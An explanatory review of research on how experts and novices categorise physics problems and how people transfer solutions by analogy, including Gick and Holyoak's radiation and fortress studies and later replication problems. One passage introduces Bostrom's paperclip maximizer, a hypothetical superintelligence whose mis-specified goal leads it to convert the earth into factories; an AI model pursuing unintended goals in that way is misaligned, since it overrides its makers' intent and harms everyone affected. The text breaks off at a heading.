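# How experts and novices sort problems, how people carry lessons between cases, and what this predicts for newcomers learning AI risk from stock examples

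## What it means to learn from an example

People learn much of what they know from examples. A teacher solves a problem on the board, or a medical student reads one patient's history, and the hope is that the learner can then handle other problems and other patients. Cognitive psychologists have asked whether learners retain the story, with its particular objects and setting, or the principle that explains its outcome.

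Most of the research rests on three findings. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) found that physicists sort problems by the law that solves them, while beginners sort them by what the problems are literally about. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) found that people who have read a story containing a useful solution often do not think of it when they face a matching problem. Educational psychologists also found that beginners learn more from studying solved problems than from solving them unaided.

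Learners can get through the examples they have studied by remembering either the story or the principle, so it is hard to tell which they have kept. The psychologists Little and McDaniel devised a task that distinguishes the two. Participants see twelve made-up words, such as "lonsink", and learn by trial and error which words name animals and which name plants. Some participants memorise the words, while others notice that the animal words end in k and the plant words in t, and both groups can reach a perfect score. The experimenter then shows them a new word, "lonsint". Participants who memorised the words tend to call it an animal because it looks like "lonsink", while those who found the rule call it a plant.

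Herzog and Goldwater (2025), in *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, gave 96 people this task and four others that also contrasted using a rule with relying on memory or resemblance. In one of the four, participants predicted how much of one invented substance a Martian organism would release after absorbing a given amount of another. The amount released followed a V, falling as the amount absorbed rose to 100 and then rising again. During training, the amounts absorbed stayed between 80 and 120, so the amounts released never went much above 50. Participants later made predictions for absorbed amounts of up to 150, at which point the correct answer is about 120. Learners who had grasped the V could work that out, while those who relied on remembered trials kept guessing within the range they had already seen.

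People who looked for the rule in one task tended to look for it in the others. Herzog and Goldwater found no relation between this tendency and scores on three working memory tests, so the memorisers were not simply short of mental capacity. Earlier studies by McDaniel and colleagues in university biology and chemistry courses suggest that the difference matters outside the laboratory. Memorisers and rule-finders did equally well on exam questions about material they had seen before, but rule-finders did better on questions that asked them to apply it to something new. An examiner who asks only about familiar examples therefore cannot tell whether students memorised them or learned the rule.

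These are tendencies, not fixed types of people. A simple instruction can move a learner from one strategy to the other, and people often use both at once. According to Fuzzy Trace Theory, one of the accounts that *Transfer in Learning New Vocabulary* reviews, every learner stores both a verbatim trace of the details and a gist trace of the essential meaning. If that is right, what matters is which trace people use when they meet a new problem.

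### The basic terms

*Surface features* are the objects, setting and wording of a problem or story. Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, give the example of a dishwasher and a clothes dryer, which look alike but work quite differently. For physics problems, Chi and colleagues defined surface features more exactly as objects in the problem, such as a spring; physics terms that appear in the text, such as friction; or arrangements of objects, such as a block on an inclined plane.

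*Deep structure* is the principle or pattern of causes that determines how to solve a problem or why a case turns out as it does. In a physics problem, it is the law that applies. Everyday cases have it too. People understand that the proverb about locking the barn door after the horse has gone applies to any precaution someone takes after the damage is done.

When people use one case to understand another, the case they already know is the *source* and the new one is the *target*. Lessons on electricity often use household plumbing as the source and an electric circuit as the target. Higher voltage makes more current flow through a wire, just as higher pressure makes more water flow through a pipe.

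*Retrieval* means being reminded of a source while facing a target. For example, someone hears that an office bought a backup drive the week after losing its files, and thinks of the proverb about shutting the barn door after the horse has bolted. Students don't have to retrieve the source when a teacher shows them both cases, and neither does an audience when someone uses an analogy in an argument.

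The remaining step is *mapping*, which means matching the parts and relations of the source to those of the target. Gentner and Smith's main example comes from Sterman and colleagues at MIT, who use a bathtub to explain carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The tub corresponds to the atmosphere, the water running in to emissions, and the water draining out to the removal of the gas. Each part has exactly one match, so the drain cannot stand for both emissions and removal. Once people have matched the parts, they can use facts about the tub to draw conclusions about the atmosphere. The water level falls only if more water drains out than runs in, so the amount of carbon dioxide will fall only if removal exceeds emissions.

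People are selective about what they carry from one case to the other. They infer nothing about the atmosphere from bubble bath, because it has no place in the system of flows that the two cases share. Matching the parts of the two cases also makes some differences easier to see. For example, the level in a tub responds quickly to a turn of the tap, whereas a change in emissions takes decades to show in the atmosphere.

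A student who has worked through the bathtub may learn a more general pattern, that any stock grows as long as more flows in than flows out. A stored general pattern like this is a *schema*. Gureckis and Goldstone (2010), in *Schema*, use the example of a classroom. Anyone who has sat in a few expects chairs and a chalkboard before opening the door, and can picture a classroom that a novel hardly describes. In research on problem solving, a schema is a pattern for a type of problem together with what to do about it. Hummel and Holyoak (1997) describe how people can form a schema from a source and a target together, once they have matched the two. People are more likely to retain the schema if it has a name, such as "stock-and-flow system", according to the entry on analogy in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

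Mapping takes place in *working memory*, the limited capacity to hold information in mind for a short time and do something with it. The standard example is mental arithmetic, where a person multiplying 23 by 7 has to remember 140 while working out 21. People who hear a new series of digits once can typically repeat no more than three or four correctly, according to the entry on working memory in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. People can hold more when the information contains familiar groupings. A string of letters is easier to repeat if it contains USA or BBC, because a person who knows the abbreviation can remember it as a single item. Schemas help in much the same way, which is one reason a problem that overwhelms a beginner can feel easy to someone who has seen many like it. Psychologists call the demand that a task makes on working memory its *cognitive load*.

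### Four uses of a case

Suppose someone reads a news story about a family who threw water on a pan of burning oil and set fire to the kitchen. The reader can do four things with this story, and may do one well and another badly.

The reader may simply remember the story, and be able to retell it a month later with the family and the kitchen in place.

A second use of an example is to recognise other cases of the same type. A reader told of a restaurant fire that began in a deep fryer sees that it is the same sort of accident as the example. Recognition can be very quick. Chi and colleagues cite Hinsley, Hayes and Simon, who found that college students could sometimes classify an algebra problem after its first phrase. On hearing "a river steamer", a student might expect a question about speeds upstream and downstream.

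The reader may also apply the case to a new problem. For example, when a pot of candle wax catches fire on the stove, the reader puts a lid on it instead of reaching for the tap. *Analogical transfer* means using the solution or lesson from one case (the source) on another that looks different (the target). Psychologists call it *spontaneous* when nobody has pointed out that the source is relevant. Transfer requires the reader to retrieve the source, map it onto the target, and then judge whether the result makes sense. In Gick and Holyoak's basic procedure for testing transfer, participants read a story that describes a problem and its solution, then face a different problem, and the experimenters record whether they find the matching solution.

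Finally, the reader may take the case as evidence for a general claim, for instance that most house fires start with cooking oil. A case that serves the first three purposes well may be worthless for this one. One fire cannot show how common such fires are, especially if a newspaper picked it because it was dramatic. If a fire brigade had invented the story for a safety leaflet, readers would learn to cover a burning pan just as well, but they would have no evidence about how fires start.

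Experiments on sorting problems, on reminding and on solved examples concern the first three uses, not the fourth. The researchers chose problems whose answers they knew, so they could score answers as right or wrong without asking what the example proved about the world. Some research on analogy comes near that question. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that analogy is a form of induction, so a conclusion can follow neatly from the source and still be false of the target. People ordinarily reject an analogy that leads to false conclusions, but Gentner and Smith note that people cannot always check the conclusions immediately, such as when they are predictions about the future.

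People also don't always remember where a conclusion came from. Gentner and Smith describe experiments by Blanchette and Dunbar in which participants read about a current issue, such as legalising marijuana, and then read an analogy to another, such as the end of Prohibition. On a later memory test, participants often said they had read statements about marijuana that they had actually inferred from matching statements about alcohol. The experiments did not measure how much weight participants later gave these inferences, but they show one way people could come to mistake an illustration for evidence.

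The difference between illustration and evidence is especially important for AI risk, meaning harm from AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. Newcomers often meet the subject through a *stock case*, a short, often repeated story or experiment. One is the paperclip maximizer, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom sketched in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a paper on superintelligence, or an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field. In his version, well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, and its highest aim becomes making paperclips. It turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The story is offered as an illustration, not as a record of events or a forecast about paperclips. The reference entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that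 the goal works as an illustration because it is so unlikely that anyone would build it in.

### How to read an effect size

Most of the experiments on learning from examples compare the average scores of two groups, or of the same people under two conditions. A difference of three points means one thing on a test of ten questions and another on a test of a hundred, so researchers convert it into an *effect size*, which expresses the difference in units of standard deviation. The standard deviation is, roughly, how far a typical score lies from the average. A common version is Hedges' g:

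g = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) ÷ standard deviation

The full formula includes a slight correction for small samples. A g of zero means no difference, and a negative g means the second group did better. Cohen's d, which many papers report instead, is nearly the same number.

The first use of a case is remembering it. *Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts* (Mar, Li and colleagues, 2021) pooled 150 comparisons from 37 articles, with 33,078 participants in all, to find out whether people understand and recall stories better than essays. In one comparison, the average comprehension score was 75 percent for stories and 64 percent for essays, with a standard deviation of about 17 points. Dividing the 11-point difference by the standard deviation gives an effect size, g, of about 0.65.

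Across all 150 comparisons, the average g was 0.55 in favour of stories, and for memory alone it was 0.72. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.55 means that the average score for a story is higher than about 71 percent of the scores for essays. A g of 0.2 would put it above 58 percent, and a g of 1 above 84 percent.

The estimate of 0.55 has a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.31 to 0.79, which is roughly the range of true averages that fit the data. The estimate may be somewhat too high, because Mar and colleagues found that the less precise comparisons tended to show larger effects. This pattern arises when researchers publish striking results and leave disappointing ones unpublished. The results also varied between comparisons far more than chance would explain. In several comparisons, people remembered the essay better than the story, so the average is a poor guide to how well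 people will remember a particular story compared with a particular essay.

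## How experts and beginners sort physics problems

Before people can apply an old case to a new problem, they have to recognise that the two belong together. Chi and colleagues studied this recognition in mechanics, the part of physics that deals with forces and motion. Mechanics suits such a study because a textbook contains hundreds of problems about things like skaters, pulleys and roller coasters, nearly all of which can be solved with a handful of laws.

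Three of those laws come up throughout the research. Newton's second law is that the force on an object equals its mass times its acceleration. Conservation of energy means that energy can change form, for instance from height into speed, but the total stays the same. Conservation of momentum means that the total of mass times velocity stays the same when objects collide or push apart, unless something outside pushes on them.

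### Piles of cards

In the first of their four studies, Chi and colleagues took 24 problems from a standard textbook and typed each on an index card. Eight advanced PhD students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics grouped the cards by how they would solve the problems. They had no pencil or paper, so they couldn't work out the answers first. They then sorted the cards again and explained their groups.

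The PhD students and undergraduates made similar numbers of groups, averaging 8.4 and 8.6 respectively. Both reproduced their first sort almost exactly on the second attempt, which suggests that the undergraduates had a system too. The PhD students took longer over the first sort, 18 minutes compared with 12.

The two groups sorted the problems differently, however. All eight undergraduates grouped a merry-go-round problem with a rotating-disk problem, and seven of them grouped two problems about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the eight PhD students grouped one of those inclined-plane problems with a spring problem, because conservation of energy solves both.

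Excluding labels that only one person used, the participants had 20 different names for their groups, and only five were used by both undergraduates and PhD students. Among the undergraduates, six had a group for springs, four for inclined planes and three for pulleys. Among the PhD students, six had a group for Newton's second law, six for energy and six for momentum. But two of the PhD students also had a group for springs, and five undergraduates and five PhD students had one for centre of mass.

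Textbook problems about springs often require the same law, so sorting by object and sorting by law can produce similar piles. For Study Two, Chi and colleagues therefore put together 20 problems in which the objects and the laws varied separately. Two of them are identical except for the final question. In both, a man lowers himself to the ground on a rope that runs over a pulley to a block lighter than he is. In one version, the student must find the tension in the rope, which the researchers classed as a force problem. In the other, the student must find the man's speed when he lands, which they classed as an energy problem.

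The results of this study come from four people. An undergraduate who had taken one mechanics course put both rope problems in a pile described as "always a block of some mass hanging down". A PhD student and a professor each put one under forces and the other under energy. The professor had already spent a good deal of time thinking about how to solve the same problems for another part of the research. The fourth person, a final-year undergraduate physics major, was somewhere in between. This student made separate piles for force problems with pulleys, springs and inclined planes, and put both rope problems in the pulley pile.

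Chi and colleagues also deliberately worded two problems in terms of energy, although solving them mainly required conservation of momentum. The undergraduate who had taken one course put both in a pile labelled "Conservation of Energy". A beginner can evidently treat the name of a law like "spring" or "pulley", as a word to look for on the card.

### What a category brings to mind

Sorting shows which problems a person groups together, but little of what the person knows about them. In Study Three, Chi and colleagues gave two experts and two beginners a series of category names, with three minutes for each name to say everything they could about problems of that kind and how to solve them.

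Given "inclined plane", one beginner talked about the angle of the plane, the block's mass and height, friction, and a possible pulley, and mentioned conservation of energy only at the end. One expert started with the laws and when each applies, then covered much the same physical features as the beginner.

The researchers rewrote these answers as rules of the form "if this, then do that". One of the expert's rules was to use conservation of energy if the plane is smooth. The beginner's rules mostly led to further quantities to find, such as the mass of the block, and some had an "if" but no "then". For example, the beginner knew that it matters whether the block is at rest, but not how to use that fact. Both had a schema for inclined planes, but only the expert's included a way to solve the problem.

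Study Four was about how people get from a problem's wording to a category. Two physicists who often taught introductory mechanics, and two students who had earned an A in it, read the 20 problems from Study Two while thinking aloud. For each problem, they named the "basic approach" they would take and the features that led them to it. The physicists named physical laws and agreed on nearly every problem. The students couldn't answer at this level, and either described problem solving in very general terms, such as thinking of formulas and relating things to one another, or began writing out detailed equations.

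The students listed features that anyone can find in the text, such as friction, gravity, a pulley or a spring. The physicists listed features such as "before and after situations" and "no external force". Chi and colleagues call these *second-order features*, because a reader has to derive them from what is on the card. For example, in one problem a girl on a motionless merry-go-round throws a rock. The reader has to infer a before, when she has the rock, and an after, when she doesn't. A physicist who sees the problem this way, and notices that nothing outside is pushing on the merry-go-round, will think of conservation of momentum.

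In a separate exercise, eight PhD students and eight beginners circled the words that helped them judge how difficult each problem was. The two groups circled much the same words. The PhD students circled fewer, and nearly all of theirs were among those the beginners had circled. This suggests that experts differ from beginners mainly in what they infer from the words, although judging difficulty isn't quite the same task as choosing an approach.

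Feil and Mestre, in *Expert-Novice Differences on a Recognition Memory Test of Physics Diagrams*, tested which details of diagrams people remember. They found that experts store features that people without college physics miss, though in a few cases only the novices had stored the feature.

In *Seeing Deep Structure From the Interactions of Surface Features*, Chi and VanLehn (2012) suggest that experts infer a problem's deep structure by first working out how the objects in the text interact, and then noticing relationships among those interactions. They describe this hypothesis as speculative. If it is correct, a teacher could train beginners to derive deep structure from surface features step by step.

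### One problem solved two ways

Chi and colleagues think that experts categorise a problem before they fully understand it. A few words are enough to suggest a category, which calls up a schema with gaps that the expert tries to fill from the rest of the text. The expert keeps the category if the text fills the gaps and tries another if it doesn't. One of the two physicists in Study Four named a first candidate after reading about a fifth of the problem, on average.

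One example is a problem that asks for the maximum compression of a spring when a block falls onto it from a height. The physicist paused after reading that the block was dropped from a height, already thinking of conservation of energy. That law requires a definite start and finish, with no energy lost to friction in between. The drop was the start, and the physicist then read about maximum compression and took that as the finish, since the block is momentarily still at its lowest point. The physicist could then state the general form of the answer, that the block's energy at the top equals the energy stored in the spring at the bottom.

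To see what difference this makes, suppose that the block has a mass M of 2 kilograms and falls from a height X of 0.8 metres above the spring. Let the spring's stiffness k be 1,000 newtons per metre, and take gravity, g, as 10 metres per second squared. If the spring is compressed by a distance x, the block falls X + x in all, and the physicist's equation is:

Mg(X + x) = ½kx²

With these numbers, x is 0.2 metres. The block loses 20 joules of potential energy in falling one metre, and a spring of this stiffness stores 20 joules when compressed by 0.2 metres.

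The beginner whose answer Chi and colleagues analyse went about it differently. Falling suggested gravity, and gravity suggested the formula F = Mg. The spring suggested another formula, F = kx (leaving out the minus sign that marks its direction). Both formulas contain an F, so the beginner set them equal:

Mg = kx

This gives a compression of 2 centimetres, a tenth of the right answer. The spring would compress that far if someone gently lowered the block until it rested there. The equation doesn't include the height of the fall, so it would give the same answer for a drop from any height. Each formula is correct on its own, but the two forces aren't equal at the lowest point. There, the spring pushes up with ten times the block's weight, which is why the block bounces.

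The PhD students in Study One took half as long again as the undergraduates to sort the problems, which is odd if experts categorise first and recognise problems almost at once. Chi and colleagues considered another account, in which people first build up a picture of the problem and then use it to choose the category. Experts would then need more time because they take the picture further, from blocks and springs to forces and energies. Chi and colleagues preferred their own account because people can often name a category after a phrase or two. The two accounts are partly compatible, since an expert could make a quick guess and then spend time checking it.

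### What larger groups do

Study One compared eight experts with eight beginners, and Studies Three and Four each compared two experts with two beginners. Later researchers tested more people and found a less clear division between the two groups.

Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre (1989), in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, asked people to judge whether problems would be solved similarly. *Hierarchical Problem Solving as a Means of Promoting Expertise* (Mestre, Dufresne and colleagues, 1988) describes the group's version of this task. Participants read a model problem and two others, then choose the one they would solve most like the model. Only one of the two shares the model's physical law. In the hardest items, only the wrong choice shares the model's objects, so a person who goes by objects will get all of these items wrong. In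 other items, both problems share the model's objects or neither does, so such a person can only guess.

Hardiman and colleagues found that experts mostly chose by law, as expected, but did worse when surface features, such as springs and pulleys, were misleading. Novices mostly went by surface features but could use the law under certain conditions. Mestre and colleagues report that 42 students who had earned at least a B in the course chose the problem with the same law 60 percent of the time. Someone going purely by objects would average 50 percent.

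It makes sense that experts still notice surface features, because they are often informative. Problems about blocks falling onto springs usually require conservation of energy. Savelsbergh, de Jong and Ferguson-Hessler (2002), in *Situational Knowledge in Physics*, describe an expert as someone who knows enough to take full advantage of a problem's features at a glance.

In the largest test, *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, Mason and Singh (2011) gave 25 problems to 180 students in a calculus-based physics course, 223 in two algebra-based classes, 21 graduate students and seven professors. Participants wrote their groups on paper instead of sorting cards. Mason and Singh counted a group as "good" if it was based on a law that can be used to solve the problems in it. They checked this standard against the ratings of three professors, who agreed with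 one another more than 95 percent of the time.

The professors did best. The graduate students overlapped heavily with the undergraduates in the calculus-based course and were much closer to them than to the professors. This is a problem for the 1981 study, which used graduate students as its experts. Among the beginners, students in the calculus-based course put 34 percent of the problems in good groups, while students in an algebra-based class who sorted the same problems put 19 percent in good groups.

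Mason and Singh also counted how many students made each of the groups that Chi and colleagues had reported. The table compares the two studies. Its algebra-based class is the one whose problems included seven from the original study.

| Group made for | 1981 undergraduates | 1981 PhD students | Algebra-based class (109) | Calculus-based class (180) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclined planes | 4 of 8 | at most 1 | 24% | 18% |
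| Pulleys | 3 of 8 | at most 1 | 16% | 2% |
| Springs | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 23% | 30% |
| Newton's second law | at most 1 | 6 of 8 | 22% | 38% |
| Energy principles | at most 1 | 6 of 8 | 42% | 73% |
| Momentum principles | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 39% | 64% |

The figures for springs and pulleys may be lower partly because fewer of Mason and Singh's problems contained them, but that doesn't explain the rows for the laws. If 73 percent of students in such courses make a group for energy, a random sample of eight would include at most one such student less than once in a thousand tries. Chance is therefore not enough to explain the difference, and the problems, the teaching, or the way the researchers read the labels must have differed too. For instance, four of the 1981 undergraduates had a group called "kinetic energy", which Chi and colleagues listed separately from energy principles. Mason and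 Singh point out that any label a graduate student used in 1981 automatically counted as a deep one.

They chose not to repeat Study Two because the professors they consulted disagreed with its scoring. Many problems have more than one correct solution, and Chi and colleagues had classified each problem by the law that gave the simplest or most elegant one. For example, a student can find the landing speed of the man on the rope from conservation of energy, or find his acceleration from Newton's second law and calculate the speed from that. The final-year student who put both rope problems under forces seemed only partly trained by the 1981 standard, but could have solved both that way.

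Interviews raised a further doubt about what card sorting measures. One student put a problem under "friction" and explained that "force" seemed too vague, since Newton's law can be used to solve so many problems. Mason and Singh concluded that students sometimes choose a concrete label even when they know which law applies. Professors did not worry that broad categories were too vague, but some put a problem under the wrong law and corrected themselves when asked how they would solve it.

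Graduate students also overestimate what beginners can do, according to *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data* (2012). In a follow-up by Singh, graduate students sorted the problems as they thought introductory students would, and their sorts were better than those the introductory students actually produced.

### How the choice of problems shapes the result

Nobody can repeat the original experiment exactly. Chi told Mason and Singh that the problems not printed in the paper had been thrown away, so only seven remain. Wolf (2012) adds in *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems* that the details of the analysis are also lost. Wolf reports that attempts to reproduce the result fail more often than not and that researchers don't publish the failures. Wolf bases this on an informal survey of physics education researchers, so the number of failures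 is hard to know.

An earlier study by Veldhuis, which Wolf describes, provides better evidence. Veldhuis tested 94 introductory students, five more advanced students and 20 professors on four sets of problems. One set imitated the 1981 problems, and another was selected similarly from the ends of textbook chapters. Neither set allowed a conclusion. For the other two sets, Veldhuis filled in a grid of objects and laws, so that each problem paired one object with one law. The professors sorted these problems by law, as Chi and colleagues had found, but the students' sorting was more complicated than grouping by object.

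Wolf's own experiment tried to find out why the result appears in some studies and not others. Eighteen physics professors and 23 introductory students sorted a large and varied set of problems, and Wolf measured how far each person's sort was from everyone else's. People differed most in how many piles they made, which was unrelated to expertise. Some professors and some students were "stackers", Wolf's term for people who make a few big piles, while others were "spreaders", who make many small ones. Expertise accounted for the second biggest difference. A researcher who compares two small groups without allowing for stacking and spreading can easily miss the effect of expertise, or mistake a chance surplus of stackers in one group for that effect.

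Other personal traits may also matter. *Card Sorting with Fewer Cards and the Same Mental Models?* (2025), a user research study of 160 people, found that personality and the tendency to reflect before answering were both related to how people sorted.

Wolf then looked at thousands of smaller selections from the same problems to see which ones distinguished professors from students. Selections of about ten problems could do so if the problems came from many different chapters, called for different methods of solution, and were easy. In the dissertation, Wolf writes that the experimenter has to "rig" the cards. Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer (2012), in *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures*, say replications so often fail because the result is sensitive to the choice of problems.

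A test of whether people sort physics problems by objects or by laws has to be rigged so that the two conflict. If every spring problem is an energy problem, both kinds of sorter will make the same pile. Psychologists who study chess also have to choose their positions carefully. Wolf recounts that experts who see a position from a real game for a few seconds can replace about 90 percent of the pieces, while novices manage 20 to 25 percent, and that the difference disappears when the pieces are placed randomly. The result with random boards does not mean that chess expertise is an illusion.

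Because the result is sensitive to the choice of problems, the 1981 percentages can't be read as a description of how beginners see physics problems in general. They come from 24 problems, most of them now lost, and another selection might have produced a much smaller difference or none. Kortemeyer (2025) still calls the experiment "notoriously difficult to replicate" in *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*. Kortemeyer supervised Wolf's dissertation, so this judgment is not independent, but Veldhuis had the same difficulty more than twenty years earlier.

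### Sorting in other subjects

The general pattern also appears outside mechanics. *Selecting analogous problems* describes a 1979 study by Silver in which good problem solvers sorted word problems by their mathematical structure, while the story influenced poor solvers more. Davidson, at the University of British Columbia, built a card sort around the goals of a first-year course in earth and ocean science. In both terms of the course, students generally moved towards sorting as the experts did.

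*Problem Representation in Experts and Novices* examines the same question in arithmetic. In the first of two experiments, people matched equations either by their digits or by a principle, such as the fact that the order of two numbers doesn't matter in addition. Experts chose the principle more often. In the second experiment, the equations differed only in the principle, and novices could use it too, but they failed to carry this over. Hardiman and colleagues' physics novices could also use deep structure under some conditions. Novices seem able to recognize principles but to rely on surface features when both are available and suggest different matches.

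An older study of electricity and magnetism gives some reason to doubt that beginners should learn to sort as experts do. De Jong and Ferguson-Hessler, whose work Wolf reviews, gave students and teaching staff 65 cards, each with one piece of knowledge on it rather than a problem. The students who did well in the course grouped together whatever they needed to solve one type of standard problem, which suited the problems they had to solve. The staff grouped the cards by general principle, in a hierarchy that is useful for advanced physics.

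The standard for grouping problems well is less clear in quantum mechanics. Wolf describes a study by Lin and Singh in which three professors judged other people's groups of problems. Two of them disliked having to call a group good or poor, and they sometimes preferred someone else's groups to their own.

### Does sorting by principle make people better at solving problems?

People who sort by law tend to be better at physics. Hardiman and colleagues found that, among novices with the same amount of experience, those who reasoned more from laws also scored higher in problem solving. Thinking of the law could help a person choose the right equations. But solving many problems could equally teach both skills, or stronger students could learn both faster. To find out, researchers have to change how people sort and see whether their solutions improve.

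Mestre and colleagues tried this with their 42 students, who solved 25 problems over five one-hour sessions. A third of them used a computer program that made them analyse each problem from the top down. They chose one of four general principles, then answered narrower questions, and the program displayed the equations that followed from their choices, whether or not those choices were right. Another third could search a database of 178 equations under headings such as "inclined plane" or "mass". The rest used a textbook, as they would for homework.

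The students with the analysis program chose the problem with the same law 56 percent of the time before the sessions and 66 percent afterwards. The database group stayed at 61 percent, and the textbook group fell from 62 to 58. On a test of problem solving, however, the analysis group rose from 29 to 41 percent, the database group from 36 to 45, and the textbook group from 32 to 44. All three groups improved with practice, and none improved significantly more than another.

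The students learned to match problems by law but got no better at solving them than the others did. This counts against the idea that sorting by law is enough, but it isn't a strong test of whether it helps. Five hours is a short time, and the program gave no feedback. The students used it correctly on fewer than half the problems, so many of them were practising the wrong analysis. Some of the same researchers (Dufresne, Gerace and colleagues, 1992) later found, in *Constraining novices to perform expert like problem analysis*, that such training can improve students' problem solving as well as shift their judgments towards deep structure.

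Ryan (2005), in *Judging Similarity Facilitates Deriving a New Solution Procedure*, improved performance in algebra with a simpler method. Forty-six people judged how similar the goals of the training problems were, and 98 others only solved the problems. Those who judged similarity were better at working out a procedure they hadn't been taught, and at using it on a harder problem.

Feedback doesn't guarantee success either. Docktor, Mestre and Ross (2012), in *Impact of a short intervention on novices' categorization criteria*, showed pairs of problems to students who were finishing an algebra-based mechanics course and asked whether each pair would be solved similarly. Some students learned only whether they were right. Others also read an explanation connecting each problem's features to the law that solves it, and these students began to mention laws more often in their reasons. But their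 answers were still poor, and they often couldn't tell which law a problem required.

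## Why a remembered story often goes unused

In the sorting experiments, people could see all the problems at once. Outside the laboratory, a person usually sees only the new problem and has to remember the old case without prompting. To find out how often people do this, Gick and Holyoak needed a problem that hardly anyone solves without help, and a story from another field that contains the solution.

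### The doctor and the general

The problem comes from the psychologist Karl Duncker, whose study of problem solving appeared in English in 1945. A patient has a malignant stomach tumour that the doctor cannot operate on. A certain kind of ray will destroy the tumour at high intensity, but it will also destroy the healthy tissue it passes through. At low intensity it harms neither. How can the doctor destroy the tumour and spare the tissue?

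A good answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that the radiation is strong only where they meet. Gick and Holyoak call this the dispersion solution. Only two of Duncker's 42 participants reached it, both after prompting. More people found the answer when Duncker wrote "particles" instead of "rays", so part of the difficulty seems to be that people don't think of a ray as something a doctor can divide.

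In the matching story, a general wants to capture a dictator's fortress. The dictator has mined every road to it with mines that explode under a large force but not under small groups. The general sends small groups down different roads, and they arrive at the fortress at the same time. The table matches the parts of the two cases.

| | Fortress story | Radiation problem |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | A fortress in the middle of a country | A tumour in the middle of healthy tissue |
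| Goal | Capture the fortress with an army | Destroy the tumour with rays |
| Full force | Strong enough, but sets off the mines | Strong enough, but destroys healthy tissue |
| Small force | Passes safely, but can't take the fortress | Passes safely, but leaves the tumour intact |
| Solution | Small groups converge by different roads | Weak rays converge from different directions |
| Source of the damage | The mines | The rays |
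| Victim of the damage | The army and nearby villages | The healthy tissue |

The two cases don't match in the last two rows. In the story the army is in danger, whereas in the problem the rays are the danger. Someone who matched the army to the rays in every detail would conclude that the doctor has to protect the rays. Describing both cases more generally, as situations where the full force can't go in by a single route, removes this difficulty.

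A description can also be too general to help. Some participants read a version in which the general knows of one road without mines. One participant took from this only that the general had some extra information, and couldn't think of anything for the doctor to do.

### With an instruction to use the story

Gick and Holyoak first tested whether people could use the story when told to. In Experiment I, ten students read it, heard that it might serve as a hint, and then worked on the radiation problem aloud. All ten reached the dispersion solution, three of them after a further reminder to use the story. None of the ten students who worked without a story reached it.

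The experimenter in these sessions asked a lot of questions, which could have steered people towards the answer, so Gick and Holyoak put everything into a booklet for Experiment II. Of the 47 students who read the fortress story, 76 percent gave the dispersion solution, compared with 8 percent of the 50 who read no story. The 76 percent includes 19 percent whose answers were incomplete, for example because they didn't say the rays should be weak.

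A third group of 45 read a story that matched the radiation problem less closely. The dictator demands a parade that people in every region can see and hear at the same time, and the general again sends small groups down different roads. The paragraph describing this solution is almost word for word the same, but the story has no attack and no mines. Still, 49 percent of this group solved the radiation problem. People can evidently take a solution from a story without matching the two problems part by part, although a closer match makes success more likely.

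Gick and Holyoak also showed other students the stories and the possible answers, and asked how likely each story was to bring each answer to mind. These students rated the parade story about as likely as the fortress story to suggest the dispersion solution. With the answer in front of them, they didn't foresee how much harder the parade story, the looser analogy, would be to use.

Several participants in Experiment I mentioned that the roads ran out from the fortress "like spokes on a wheel". The radiation problem contains no such detail, so the image may have given them the idea that rays can come from many sides. Hashemi and Tubau (2025), in *The effect of spatial structures on analogical problem solving*, tested this with 128 students by removing the road layout from half the copies of the story. After a hint, 31 percent of those with the full story solved the radiation problem, compared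 with 14 percent of those without the layout. In each group, 92 percent had summarised the story correctly, so misunderstanding it wasn't the obstacle.

### Fewer alternatives, and some bad ones

Students in Experiment II wrote down every idea that occurred to them, including those they rejected. Those who had read no story proposed an average of 2.12 solutions other than the dispersion solution, compared with 1.40 for those who had read the parade story and 1.17 for those who had read the fortress story.

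Students with the fortress story rarely suggested that the doctor protect the healthy tissue, for instance by shielding it or making it less sensitive, instead of changing the path of the rays. Only 2 percent suggested something of this kind, compared with 16 percent of those with the parade story and 28 percent of those without a story. A participant in Experiment I told the experimenter he liked his first solution so much that "it's hard to come up with any others".

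The averages overstate the loss because they leave out the dispersion solution, which the story supplied. Counting it once for each student who gave it brings the averages to about 2.2 ideas without a story and 1.9 with the fortress story. Students who read the fortress story had nearly as many ideas as those without a story, but the dispersion solution had replaced several others. The instruction to use the story can't fully explain this, since the parade group had the same instruction and kept more of the protective ideas.

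The narrowing did little harm in this problem because dispersion is a good answer. Transfer was less helpful in Experiment III. Gick and Holyoak gave 45 students the general's problem without its solution and asked for suggestions. They then gave the students the radiation problem and told them the first problem might help. Of the 24 who had suggested sending small groups down one road one after another, ten (42 percent) proposed spreading the ray treatment over time, compared with three of the other 21 (14 percent).

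Staggering the soldiers' arrival might work for the general, because those who arrive early can wait for the rest, but staggering the rays doesn't help the doctor. Rays can't be held at the tumour until more arrive, and however the doctor spaces the treatment, it affects the tumour and the healthy tissue equally. The difference between the two groups is only just statistically significant, and the students chose their own solutions to the first problem, so those who like gradual approaches may have proposed them both times. Some students may also have written the idea down without believing in it.

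Experiment I, which used groups of ten, supports the same conclusion. In another version of the story, the general digs a tunnel under the mines. The tumour problem rules out an operation, but eight of the ten students who read this version proposed cutting or tunnelling through to the tumour, compared with 43 percent of everyone else. Four of the eight did so only after the experimenter reminded them to use the story, and some recognised that the idea broke the rules.

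### Without the instruction

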